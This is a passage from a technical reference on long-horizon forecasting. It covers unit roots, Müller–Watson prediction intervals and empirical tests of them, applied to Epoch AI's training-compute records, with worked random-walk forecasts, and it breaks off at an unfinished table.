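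The change in measured growth from one year to the next is w(t) + u(t) − u(t−1). If q is zero, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5, because noise that raises one change lowers the next. If q is 0.05 and the noise is 0.3, the correlation is −0.493. With 15 changes, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.18, so the estimate is nearly as likely to fall below −0.5 as above it. Only a negative variance could produce a correlation below −0.5. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide to replicating the calculations in statistical software, notes that the likelihood can reach its peak at a negative value. Since a variance cannot be negative, the estimate of q stops at zero.

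Maximum likelihood uses more than this one correlation, but slower movements are not very informative in a short record either. A forecaster could compare average growth in the first and last eight years of a 16-year record. With the same numbers, wandering growth would typically produce a difference of 0.12 and noise alone would produce 0.15, so one such comparison could not show which was responsible.

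Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, found that maximum likelihood has a large probability of estimating the variance of changes in trend growth as exactly zero. They proposed running a standard test for instability, then finding the amount of variation that would typically produce that result. For postwar US output per person, maximum likelihood implied that trend growth had never changed. At the upper end of their alternative estimates, annual trend growth had fallen by 0.9 percentage points since the 1950s. Over 25 years, that difference compounds to about a quarter of output.

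An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that growth is constant. Other methods can avoid the pile-up. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) recasts the problem as a regression in which the chance of a pile-up is negligible. But the corrections are easy to misapply. In *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, Buncic (2021) argues that Laubach and Williams applied Stock and Watson's method to a misspecified model in their well-known estimates of the natural rate of interest, so the method could not recover the quantity it was supposed to measure. Even a better estimator cannot make a 16-year record much more informative about slow changes in growth.

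### What happens to long-horizon forecasts

A forecaster who estimates ρ and projects it h years ahead uses the share ρ̂^h, where ρ̂ is the estimate. When h is a sizeable fraction of T, this share is approximately exp(−ĉh/T). Because ĉ remains uncertain however long the record is, the forecast does not converge to the correct value as the sample grows.

Phillips (1995), in *Impulse Response and Forecast Error Variance Asymptotics in Nonstationary VAR's*, proves a general version of this result for models that forecast several related series together. At long horizons, the estimated effects of a shock converge to random quantities instead of the true effects. The estimated variance of the forecast error is also wrong and tends to be too small. Models avoid these problems if they impose the correct number of long-run relationships between the series, or a reliable estimate of that number. This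 is hard to do with AI data because the links between compute, algorithms and capability are in question.

A forecast interval that assumes a normal distribution may have the wrong shape as well as the wrong width. For a single series without drift, the forecast error is the effect of future shocks plus (ρ^h − ρ̂^h) times today's deviation. Kemp (1999), in *The Behavior of Forecast Errors from a Nearly Integrated AR(1) Model*, lets the sample and the horizon grow together and finds that the error has two independent parts, only one of which is normally distributed.

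Assuming that today's growth rate will last can be better than estimating ρ. In the example above, with a true c of 1, this assumption overstates the share left after one year by 6 percentage points, while the average regression estimate understates it by 24. After ten years the two errors are about equal, at 46 and 51 points. But if the true c is 5, the assumption is wrong by 96 points after ten years and the regression by about 4. These figures leave out the scatter of the regression estimates, which is a further reason not to estimate ρ.

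Turner (2004), in *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)*, calculates the value of c at which the estimated model and the random walk have the same expected squared error for each forecast horizon. One model forecasts better below this value and the other above it, so the forecaster still needs an estimate of c to choose between them.

*Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root* (Hansen, 2010) compares one-step-ahead forecasts from estimating every parameter with those from imposing a unit root, in a model with a linear trend. When c is 0, the average error is 7.3 from estimating and 1 from imposing a unit root. The two methods are equally good when c is about 8.5. For a 16-year record, estimating is therefore better only if half of a deviation from the trend disappears within about 16 months. The boundary would be somewhat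 different for a growth rate with a constant mean, or for ten-year forecasts.

### Testing for a unit root before forecasting

Hansen finds that using a test to choose between assuming permanence and estimating ρ beats always estimating ρ only when c is very small. This method, which assumes permanence unless the data reject it, performs well in that case but badly over a wide range of intermediate values of c. At those values, the test often fails to reject a unit root even though assuming one already causes appreciable error.

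Other automatic rules also have defects, and the choice of rule largely determines the answer. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, chooses the unit root almost every time in large samples, whatever c is. The more lenient Akaike criterion gives results close to those from always estimating.

Diebold and Kilian (2000) report that testing first routinely improves forecasts. Hansen replies that they looked only at very small and very large values of c, where the procedure works well, and that the tables in Stock's 1996 paper on long horizons show the same weakness at values in between. Hansen studied forecasts one step ahead, while Diebold and Kilian were mainly concerned with longer ones, so his reply doesn't settle whether to test before making a ten-year forecast. But it does cast doubt on testing when c is intermediate, and a forecaster with a short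 AI record can't rule out such a value.

Averaging the two forecasts seems more promising than choosing between them. A weighted average of the unit-root forecast and the estimated forecast had lower risk than the fully estimated forecast for every value of c that Hansen considered. *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (2023) extends this approach to longer horizons, with weights based on each method's past forecast errors, and finds support for it in US monthly data up to 12 months ahead. But a 16-year record provides at most six ten-year forecasts for setting the weights, even if the first uses only a single year of data, and they all overlap, so the weights would be little better than a guess.

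### Whether unit roots can be identified at all

Some economists doubt that data can ever separate permanent shocks from very persistent ones. A near-unit root can be mistaken for a unit root. The opposite mistake is also possible, because adding a random walk with tiny shocks to a stationary series gives it a unit root that nobody could detect in a short record. According to Stock, Christiano and Eichenbaum argued in 1990 that models with and without a unit root could both reproduce the patterns in US output, and Cochrane had earlier criticised the reliance on tests that do not show the uncertainty about persistence.

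In *The Impossibility of Consistent Discrimination Between I(0) and I(1) Processes*, Müller (2008) proves that no procedure can be sure to classify a series correctly as I(0) or I(1), even with unlimited data. The result holds when I(0) is defined broadly, as any process whose accumulated sum looks like a random walk in large samples, and I(1) as any process whose yearly changes are I(0). Müller also shows that, given enough data, a valid test can detect with near certainty that a series does not have a unit root, but no useful test can do the same for a series that is not stationary. In principle, then, a forecaster could learn that changes in AI growth fade, but could never establish in the same way that they are permanent.

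The theorem depends on broad definitions of the two classes, and under narrower ones, large samples can separate them. In practice, the distinction hardly matters for short forecasts. One year ahead, the difference between a c of 0 and a c of 1 is only six percentage points of an already small deviation. A policymaker needs to know how large a shock's effect will be after two or three years, and the data may be enough to estimate that even if they aren't enough to establish whether the effect ever disappears.

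That reply is convincing for the forecasts economists usually make, but becomes less so as the horizon ratio rises. At a ratio of 0.15, about that of a ten-year forecast from postwar US data, 86% of unusual growth remains if c is 1. For a ten-year forecast from the seven-year record of frontier language models, the same c leaves 24%, while a c of 0 still leaves all of it. The forecaster needs to know whether a shock lasts ten years, not whether it lasts for ever, but seven years of data provide little evidence about ten-year persistence.

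A Bayesian forecaster can assign prior probabilities to the possible values of ρ instead of choosing one. With a short record, however, the conclusions depend heavily on those probabilities. *Bayesian Approaches to the 'Unit Root' Problem* (Stock 1991) discusses work by Phillips that found much weaker evidence against a unit root under one supposedly neutral prior than under another. Müller and Watson start from Bayesian intervals and widen them until they have the stated coverage for every degree of persistence their model allows.

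## Prediction intervals that allow for unknown persistence

Müller and Watson designed their method to give forecasters who cannot measure persistence an interval that is wide enough whatever its value. The method uses only the slowest movements in a record and does not try to settle on a single value for persistence.

### A few slow averages

The target is average growth over the next h years. To forecast it, Müller and Watson reduce the whole record to its average growth rate, m, and a small number q of weighted averages. The weights follow cosine waves:

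X(j) = (1/T) × the sum over all years t of √2 cos[jπ(t − ½)/T] × x(t)

Here x(t) is growth in year t, and j runs from 1 to q. The j-th wave has a period of 2T/j years. The first wave completes half a cycle during the record, so X(1) compares early growth with late growth. The second completes a full cycle, so X(2) compares growth at the two ends of the record with growth in the middle.

For the US data from 1947 to 2014, Müller and Watson set q at 12, which gives the fastest wave a period of about 11 years. They discard faster movements because quarterly fluctuations in growth help predict the next 25 years only if a tightly specified model links the two, and a wrong model would make them misleading. Doubling q to 24 would shorten the intervals by about 8% on average, which Müller and Watson thought too small a gain for the extra risk.

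Averaging also simplifies the statistics. An average of many shocks is approximately normal even if the individual shocks are not, provided no single shock is large enough to dominate. In large samples, the X(j) and the deviation of future growth from m are therefore approximately jointly normal.

### The interval when persistence is known

A forecaster who knew the persistence of growth would know how the slow averages are related to future growth, apart from the overall size of the fluctuations. Estimating that size from q averages leads to Student's t distribution with q degrees of freedom. In the simplest case, growth has no long-lasting dependence (the I(0) case), and the interval for average growth is

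m ± t(q) × s_LR × √(1/T + 1/h), with s_LR² = (T/q) × [X(1)² + … + X(q)²]

The multiplier t(q) is 1.78 for a 90% interval with 12 averages. The long-run standard deviation, s_LR, measures yearly shocks together with any short-lived tendency of good years to follow good years. Multiplying the interval by h turns the last factor into √(h + h²/T), so the result is the earlier interval for a random walk with drift, but with a different estimate of s.

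If growth is more persistent, the t distribution still applies, but the interval becomes wider and its centre moves from the average growth over the record towards recent growth.

The method assumes that growth has no deterministic (fixed upward or downward) trend, that any breaks come often enough for their effects to average out, and that volatility does not shift permanently.

### Allowing for every degree of persistence

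The spectrum of a series describes how much of its variation comes from cycles of each length. Frequencies near zero correspond to the longest cycles. Growth is persistent if the spectrum rises steeply as frequency approaches zero, and has no long-lasting dependence if the spectrum is flat there. With 60 years of data, the uncertainty of a 30-year forecast depends almost entirely on cycles longer than ten years.

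Müller and Watson describe this part of the spectrum with three parameters:

S(ω) is proportional to [1/(ω² + c²)]^d + b²

The frequency ω is measured relative to the length of the record, and c is the local-to-unity parameter from the previous section. The parameter d controls how steeply the spectrum rises, and b adds noise that does not persist. If b and c are zero, d = 0 gives the I(0) case and d = 1 makes the growth rate a random walk. When d is between 0 and 1, shocks to growth fade very slowly. When d is negative, later growth partly offsets past shocks.

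The next step is a Bayesian interval, which sets b and c to zero and treats every d from −0.4 to 1.0 as equally likely before seeing the data. Each value of d implies its own t distribution for future growth, and the forecaster averages these distributions, giving more weight to values of d that fit the 12 slow averages better. The best fit for US inflation is d = 0.65, while any d from −0.4 to 0.2 fits output per person reasonably well.

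A Bayesian interval has the right coverage only on average over the assumed values of d. At a horizon ratio of 0.5, a nominal 90% interval covers the outcome only 81% of the time for the least favourable value of d. Müller and Watson therefore widen the interval until it covers the outcome at least 90% of the time for every admissible combination of b, c and d. Many intervals meet this condition, so they look for the one that is shortest on average and still contains the Bayesian interval.

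Widening the interval to allow for every d is not enough if b and c stay at zero, because coverage can still fall to 84%. In most of the hardest cases to cover, short-lived noise hides a slowly wandering average. Maximum likelihood also tends to estimate in this situation that growth never wanders.

### Intervals for US output and inflation

The table gives Müller and Watson's 90% intervals for average annual growth in US output per person and average annual consumer price inflation, in percent.

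| Forecast horizon in years (h) | Horizon ratio | Output per person, Bayesian | Output per person, widened | Inflation, Bayesian | Inflation, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 | −1.2 to 6.0 | −1.4 to 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 | −1.8 to 6.5 | −2.6 to 6.8 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 | −2.5 to 7.2 | −4.4 to 8.5 |
| 75 | 1.10 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 | −3.1 to 7.9 | −5.8 to 9.8 |

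The Bayesian interval for average growth in output per person narrows at longer horizons because good and bad years average out. The lower end of the widened interval instead falls, because it allows for the slow growth before 2014 to persist. With either interval, the level of output becomes less certain as the horizon lengthens. Average growth of −0.9% for 75 years would halve output per person, while 3.2% would multiply it by 11.

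For inflation, the assumption about persistence matters even more. The I(0) formula gives a 25-year interval of 1.4% to 5.7%, less than half the width of the widened interval. Müller and Watson acknowledge that their inflation intervals may look too wide, but point out that Japan's inflation averaged below zero from 2003 to 2013. Prices of inflation derivatives in 2011 also implied about a 15% probability that US prices would fall over the following decade, and the Bayesian calculation gives 11%.

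A plausible interval can come from a poor method. The US Congressional Budget Office had published an 80% interval for 75-year growth that almost matches the Bayesian one, 1.3% to 2.5%. According to Müller and Watson, the Office made two errors that happened to cancel. It ignored the uncertainty in its estimated parameters, which made its interval too narrow, and it ignored the tendency of output to make up for past shocks, which made the interval too wide.

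### Checks with breaks and with real data

Müller and Watson simulated 65 years of data with breaks modelled on those in postwar US series, then forecast over a horizon half that long. When average growth shifted, as in US labour productivity, the widened 90% intervals covered the outcome 90% to 94% of the time. They did about as well when only volatility shifted. In a simulation of inflation, where the size of the lasting shocks changed, coverage fell to between 79% and 87%. The method is therefore fairly robust to breaks like past ones, but no method can protect against breaks of arbitrary size after the record ends.

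In one historical example, the interval was instead too wide, because the economy became much more stable after the sample ended. Using data from 1901 to 1946, the I(0) formula gives a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average US growth over the next 46 years. Growth turned out to be 2.1%, well inside the interval, but with postwar volatility the interval would have been only 1.3% to 2.4%.

Daily financial data allow many more tests. The widened 90% intervals covered average stock returns 93% of the time and average interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills 85% of the time. The I(0) intervals covered average returns 88% of the time, but average interest rates, which are very persistent, only 24% of the time.

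In *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series*, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu compared the method with simpler alternatives on the same kinds of data. For stock returns at the longest horizon, its coverage was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of one simple method, but its intervals were about twice as wide. For Treasury bill rates, the simple methods had better coverage and narrower intervals. Chudý and colleagues had set those methods to treat the rates as having a unit root. Intervals based on a good assumption about persistence can therefore beat intervals that allow for every possibility, but it is difficult to know which assumption is good.

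### How many slow averages the AI records contain

Müller and Watson did not apply their method to AI, and the following count is this reference's own calculation. It is the number of cosine averages in each record with a period longer than ten years, the length of the forecast. In a record of T years, the j-th average has a period of 2T/j years, so the count rises by roughly one for every five years the record covers. The US row uses Müller and Watson's own choice of 12 averages, all with periods above 11 years.

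| Record | Span in years (T) | Slow averages (q) | Multiplier for a 90% interval | Chance that s_LR is wrong by more than a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US macroeconomic series | 68 | 12 | 1.78 | 0.4% |
| Training compute, notable models | 16 | 3 | 2.35 | 15% |
| METR time horizons, all versions joined | about 7.5 | 1 | 6.31 | 43% |
| ECI, record-setting models | 4.7 | 0 | none | – |

The last column assumes normally distributed averages and growth without long-lasting dependence. With a single average, the estimate of s_LR depends on one number, which may be close to zero by chance. The multiplier has to be 6.31 to compensate for cases where the estimate is far too small.

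The slow averages are also the method's only evidence about persistence. The method divides them by their overall size before comparing degrees of persistence, so that the units of the data don't matter. With a single average, this leaves only +1 or −1, which are equally likely whatever the persistence. The data then don't change the weights assumed for different values of d, and the Bayesian interval depends entirely on those weights. With three averages, there are two free numbers to estimate three parameters.

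The earlier worked example used growth of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, shocks of 0.3 and 16 years of data, and gave a ten-year interval of 4.4 to 8.6 orders of magnitude. It treated all 16 yearly changes as independent evidence about s. With three slow averages and the same estimate of s, the interval is 3.7 to 9.3. With one average from 7.5 years of data, it is −2.6 to 15.6, and at the lower end training compute would fall by a factor of about 450.

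That last interval is unsuitable as a forecast because it leaves out everything known about chip production, budgets and electricity supply, and it depends on the ten-year cutoff. A forecaster with good reason to believe that yearly shocks are independent can also use the faster movements and get a much narrower interval. The count shows how much of that precision comes from assuming independence, because the record contains so little direct evidence about movements lasting a decade.

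Another reason to doubt even the three-average interval is that AI growth may have a deterministic trend. Suppose growth averaged 0.65 orders of magnitude a year over 16 years but rose by 0.02 every year, with no shocks. The I(0) formula would treat the steady rise as random fluctuation, with an s_LR of 0.21, and give a ten-year interval of 4.5 to 8.5 orders of magnitude. If the rise continued, actual growth over those ten years would be 9.1 orders of magnitude, which is above the interval.

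The method was developed for longer records, and its precomputed inputs reflect that. Chudý and colleagues note that these inputs cover only 12 averages and horizon ratios from 0.075 to 1.5. A ten-year forecast from the ECI has a ratio of 2.1, which is above that range.

### A test on 150 years of data

Earlier work by Stock, Phillips and Kemp showed that standard formulas for long-run uncertainty fail when persistence is unknown, but did not supply a replacement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested on 136 series whether any replacement works in practice. The study appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in February 2026 and has since been published in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

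The series cover ten variables in 7 to 18 countries each, mostly from the 1870s to 2020. Lunsford and West made their first forecasts from 48 years of data, compared them with what happened next, then moved forward a year and did it again. They used 68% intervals because outcomes far in the tails are too rare to check, even with this much data.

Six variables are plausibly stationary, meaning they tend to return to a stable average: the growth rates of output per person, productivity, money and population, plus inflation and stock returns. The other four are persistent enough to be plausibly non-stationary: short-term interest rates, long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the ratio of investment to output.

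Three of the six methods are simple. One treats each year's value as independent, another carries a fixed share of each deviation into the next year (an AR(1) model), and the third is a random walk. The other three are versions of Müller and Watson's method. One assumes the I(0) case, another assumes a random walk, and the third is the Bayesian interval for unknown d, without the final widening. The table shows the median coverage of the 68% intervals.

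| Method | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 50% | 42% | 13% | 9% |
| AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 70% | 72% |
| Müller–Watson, I(0) | 64% | 58% | 35% | 22% |
| Müller–Watson, random walk | 77% | 86% | 63% | 61% |
| Müller–Watson, unknown d | 73% | 67% | 56% | 39% |

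The AR(1) model and the unknown-d method were reasonably calibrated at both horizons for the stationary variables, while a plain random walk did best for the non-stationary ones. This partly answers the pessimists, because it shows that a forecaster can sometimes get an interval of about the right width 25 years ahead without a precise estimate of persistence or an elaborate method.

It is only partial because no method worked well for both groups. For stationary variables, the random walk's intervals were typically 6.6 times as wide as those of the independent-values method at ten years, and 14 times as wide at 25. A forecaster therefore has to decide which group a variable belongs to. Lunsford and West sorted theirs using persistence estimates from the whole exercise, including years that the early forecasts could not have used. Sorting each series separately barely changed the results,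 but this too relied on long samples.

Coverage also varied widely between variables, which the medians do not show. In their online-only appendix, Lunsford and West report that the random walk's ten-year coverage was 75% for real exchange rates but only 46% for long-term interest rates. At 25 years, the figures were 82% and 24%. "Reasonably calibrated" is therefore a fair description of the group as a whole, but not of long-term interest rates.

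The test's labels are easy to misread when applied to AI. Its random walk has no drift and describes the variable itself, which for output is the growth rate. A random walk with drift in log output therefore corresponds to the independent-values method, which did well for growth in output per person, with coverage of 65% at ten years and 70% at 25. The equivalent for training compute is a random walk with drift in log compute, but it would be a good choice only if growth in compute persists about as little as growth in output.

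Central forecasts for the stationary variables did not improve along with coverage. At ten years, the average of past growth had about the same typical error as the AR(1) and unknown-d forecasts. Chudý and colleagues cite a test by Breitung and Knüppel (2018) in which economic forecasts became uninformative after several quarters. Intervals can still have good coverage in that case, since an interval can represent uncertainty accurately without reducing it much.

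At 50 years, Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated method for either group. In the version of the test that always used 48 years of data, the ratios of forecast horizon to data length were about 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for the three horizons. A ten-year forecast from the full training-compute record has a ratio of 0.6, close to the middle case. One from frontier language models since 2020 has a ratio of 1.4, which is beyond the range tested. Even the 50-year result is weak evidence, because each series allows only two non-overlapping forecasts.

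With 48 years set aside for the first estimate, each series allowed at most ten non-overlapping tests, even for ten-year forecasts. Pooling many countries helped, but their histories are far from independent because they shared wars and depressions. The 16-year compute record is too short for this kind of test, and AI has no separate countries to pool, though other technologies may be a partial substitute.

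## Training compute from 2010 to 2026

The worked examples so far have assumed a drift of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and shocks of 0.3. Analysts can estimate both from the record of training compute, but the results depend on which models they count and how they estimate compute that developers have not disclosed.

### Which models count

Epoch AI calculates several of its growth rates from "notable" models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art or has similar historical importance. Staff can also add models at their discretion. In 2024 the citation threshold was 1,000, so growth rates published in different years are based on slightly different sets of models.

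A frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI's earlier definition, from 2022, covered models well above the average compute of their time. Epoch AI applied both definitions to the same data for 2010 to May 2024 and found growth of 3.7x a year under the old one and 5.3x under the new one. Compounded over ten years, the two rates give totals that differ by a factor of 36. Neither estimate falls within the other's 90% interval.

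Coverage is thinner for the early years. In June 2026 the database held 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, compared with 2,337 from later years.

### How analysts estimate a model's compute

Developers sometimes report training compute. When they don't, analysts can estimate it by counting operations. A standard language model uses about six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment it processes in training. Analysts can also multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs.

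The two methods can agree closely when a developer publishes enough detail. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) gives 4.7×10^17 operations by counting and 5.0×10^17 from two graphics chips running for five and a half days.

Many leading developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute. For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI could only put the duration between 90 and 165 days. When such details are missing, Epoch AI can fit curves relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then use them to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its scores. This method overestimates the compute used by models with unusually efficient algorithms.

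Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts entries into three grades of confidence, whose 90% intervals extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the least certain grade because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time.

Other recent models have no estimate, including 27 of the 49 models from 2025 in an Epoch AI table that runs to September of that year. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among them. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5×10^26 operations. The leading companies have probably done larger runs without disclosing them, since their spending on compute has kept growing rapidly.

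### Published growth rates

In 2018, OpenAI analyzed well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be correct within a factor of two or three, but it gave no interval for the growth rate.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) distinguishes the years before deep learning, the deep learning era from about 2010, and a group of very large models from about 2016. Its dataset became the one Epoch AI maintains today.

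| Source | Models | Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | selected prominent results | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | none |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 notable models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 3.8x–5.3x (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | very large models | 2016–2022 | 2.3x | 1.6x–3.0x (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x (90%) |
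| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | notable models | since 2010 | 4.4x | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4x–6x (90%) |

The estimates for all notable models since 2010 have stayed between 4.1x and 4.4x, partly because they share much of their data. Estimates for the largest models vary more. The 4.2x rate since 2018 excludes two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3x.

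Epoch AI's intervals in the 2024 rows come from a bootstrap, which draws many samples from the list of models, fits a line to each and records how much the slope varies. The intervals show how much the result depends on which models are in the list. But a surge of investment in one year affects many models at once, and resampling the same models cannot show what growth would have been without it.

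The years since GPT-3 allow a rough test of this method. Using only models from before June 2020, Epoch AI obtained 90% intervals for annual growth of 2.7x to 3.8x for notable models and 5.9x to 8.0x for frontier models. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known run grew by 4.2x a year, which falls between the two intervals. This is only one test, with a single model at each end, but a random-walk interval would have been wide enough to include this growth rate.

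### The 2018 rate extended to today

OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, had used about 1.5×10^23 operations, 300,000 times as many as AlexNet. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken 2.4×10^31 operations, nearly 50,000 times Grok 4's estimated total. Extended to December 2026, the trend gives 7×10^32 operations, about 1.5 million times the total for the largest known run.

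The error looks smaller when expressed in years. Extrapolating the 2018 trend would have put a training run of Grok 4's size in early 2021, a little over four years too early.

A cost calculation would have shown that the trend could not continue for long. In 2018 OpenAI thought that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars. If a cluster cost $5 million then and chip performance per dollar grew 1.49x a year, the recent rate, a run on the trend in July 2025 would have needed about $37 trillion of hardware, assuming it lasted as long as the earlier run. OpenAI put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long such growth could last. OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years, but warned that past growth could not show how long.

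OpenAI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's table now lists the model at 6.5×10^20 operations, about 230 times less than OpenAI's figure. Even without AlphaGo Zero, the record for training compute grew 11-fold a year from AlexNet to Google's translation system GNMT in September 2016. It then rose only a third by the end of 2018.

Extending the slower growth of very large models, as measured in 2022, instead underestimates later training compute. Growth of 2.3x a year from the largest run known at the time gives 5×10^25 operations for July 2025, a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Even the upper end of the 95% interval gives a result nearly four times too small.

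### A random walk fitted to the record runs

The calculations in the rest of this section are our own unless we name a source. The table shows the largest training run in Epoch AI's data at the end of each year, counting only models from 2010 onwards.

| End of year | Record model | Operations | Logarithm (base 10) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | RNN LM | 5.4×10^16 | 16.73 | – |
| 2011 | unchanged | 5.4×10^16 | 16.73 | 0.00 |
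| 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | 6.0×10^17 | 17.78 | 1.05 |
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | 2.6×10^18 | 18.41 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip | 3.0×10^20 | 20.48 | 2.06 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3.8×10^20 | 20.58 | 0.10 |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6×10^21 | 21.82 | 1.24 |
| 2017 | unchanged | 6.6×10^21 | 21.82 | 0.00 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 8.7×10^21 | 21.94 | 0.12 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1×10^23 | 23.04 | 1.10 |
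| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 | 23.49 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0×10^24 | 24.30 | 0.81 |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7×10^24 | 24.43 | 0.13 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^25 | 25.70 | 1.27 |
| 2024 | unchanged | 5.0×10^25 | 25.70 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0×10^26 | 26.70 | 1.00 |

The forecast then takes four steps.

1. The drift is total growth divided by the span, (26.70 − 16.73)/15 = 0.664 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.6x.
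2. The standard deviation of the 15 changes, s, is 0.62, about twice the value in the earlier examples.
3. The standard error of a ten-year forecast is s√(h + h²/T), or 0.62 × √(10 + 100/15) = 2.5.
4. With the multiplier from Student's t distribution, 1.76, the 90% interval for growth over the decade is 6.6 ± 4.5, or 2.2 to 11.1 orders of magnitude.

That interval is probably too wide, because the yearly changes tend to offset one another. The correlation between one year's change and the next (the first autocorrelation) is −0.52. A random walk would give a value near zero, with a standard error of about 0.26, and independent deviations from a trend line would give about −0.5. This suggests that shocks fade, but 15 changes are too few to rule out a random walk.

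Release dates explain part of this pattern. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used seven times the training compute of Gemini Ultra. If xAI had released it eight weeks earlier, growth would have been 0.85 instead of zero in 2024, and only 0.15 in 2025. Accidents of timing like this make s larger but do not accumulate over a decade.

The slow averages from Müller and Watson's method give less weight to such accidents. The three slowest, with periods of 30, 15 and 10 years, imply a long-run standard deviation of only 0.25 a year. The next table compares the resulting interval with three others.

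| Method | 90% interval for annual growth | 90% interval for growth over ten years, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, all 15 yearly changes | 2.4x–8.8x | 2.2–11.1 |
| Random walk, three slow averages | 3.3x–6.5x | 4.3–9.0 |
| Trend line through the 16 year-end records | 4.1x–5.2x | 5.5–8.1 |
| Regression on 333 notable models, extended | 3.7x–4.6x | 5.7–6.6 |

The slow averages seem the best compromise, although an estimate of s from three numbers is very uncertain. Their ten-year interval is five times as wide as the interval from the regression on 333 models, which allows for error in the growth rate but not for future shocks. For annual growth alone, their interval is still about three times as wide in logarithms, partly because the regression treats the 333 models as independent.

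The choice of yearly date matters little. Records taken at mid-year, from 2011 to 2026, give the same drift, an s of 0.57 and an autocorrelation of −0.39. Individual entries matter more:

- Two language models from 2007 used more compute than anything in the table before 2013. If the series starts from the larger of them, at 1.4×10^18 operations, the drift falls from 4.6x to 3.7x a year.
- Without SNM-skip, a Google language model from December 2014, s falls to 0.51 and the autocorrelation moves to −0.41. The drift does not change.
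- If Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as estimated, the drift is really 5.4x. The forecast level for 2035 then rises by 1.7 orders of magnitude, because the error affects both the starting point and the slope. If Grok 4 used ten times less, Grok 3 would hold the record at 3.5×10^26 operations, and the drift would fall only to 4.5x.

If a forecaster had used the same method at the end of 2017 with Epoch AI's current figures, the central forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 4×10^27 operations, about nine times too high. With OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, it would have been 7,000 times too high. Both 90% intervals would have contained the outcome, but they would have extended about six orders of magnitude on either side of the forecast, which is too wide for most planning.

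### Differences from economic output

Growth in compute is large relative to its shocks. A typical yearly shock equals just under one year of growth, compared with five years in the example of Algeria's output per person. The estimated drift is about four standard errors above zero, even with the larger value of s. Even at the lower end of the widest ten-year interval, compute would grow about 150-fold. The trend has therefore almost certainly been upward, and the data are sufficient to estimate its rough size.

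A compute record can also never fall, whereas economic output shrinks in a recession. If every developer trained smaller models for two years, the record would stay flat, as it did in three of the 15 years above. Its changes therefore cannot follow a normal distribution, and the random-walk formula gives some probability to impossible declines. A series tracking the compute of typical frontier models would be better for detecting a downturn.

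Errors in compute estimates tend to bias a record series upward, because an overestimate can set a false record that lasts for years, while an underestimate of a smaller model has no effect. A constant bias would not change the growth rate, but the bias may have grown, because estimates have become less certain as developers disclose less. Undisclosed runs have the opposite effect, since omitting them can only make the known record too low.

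### Spending, chips and run length

Training compute is the product of the money invested in a cluster, the chips' performance per dollar, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that is used. Epoch AI used a slightly different breakdown for models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when released. It found annual growth of 1.41x in the speed of each chip, 1.69x in the number of chips and 1.53x in run length. These multiply to 3.6x, below the directly measured 4.2x because some models lack data for one or more components.

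More recent figures cover spending and chip production as well.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Period |
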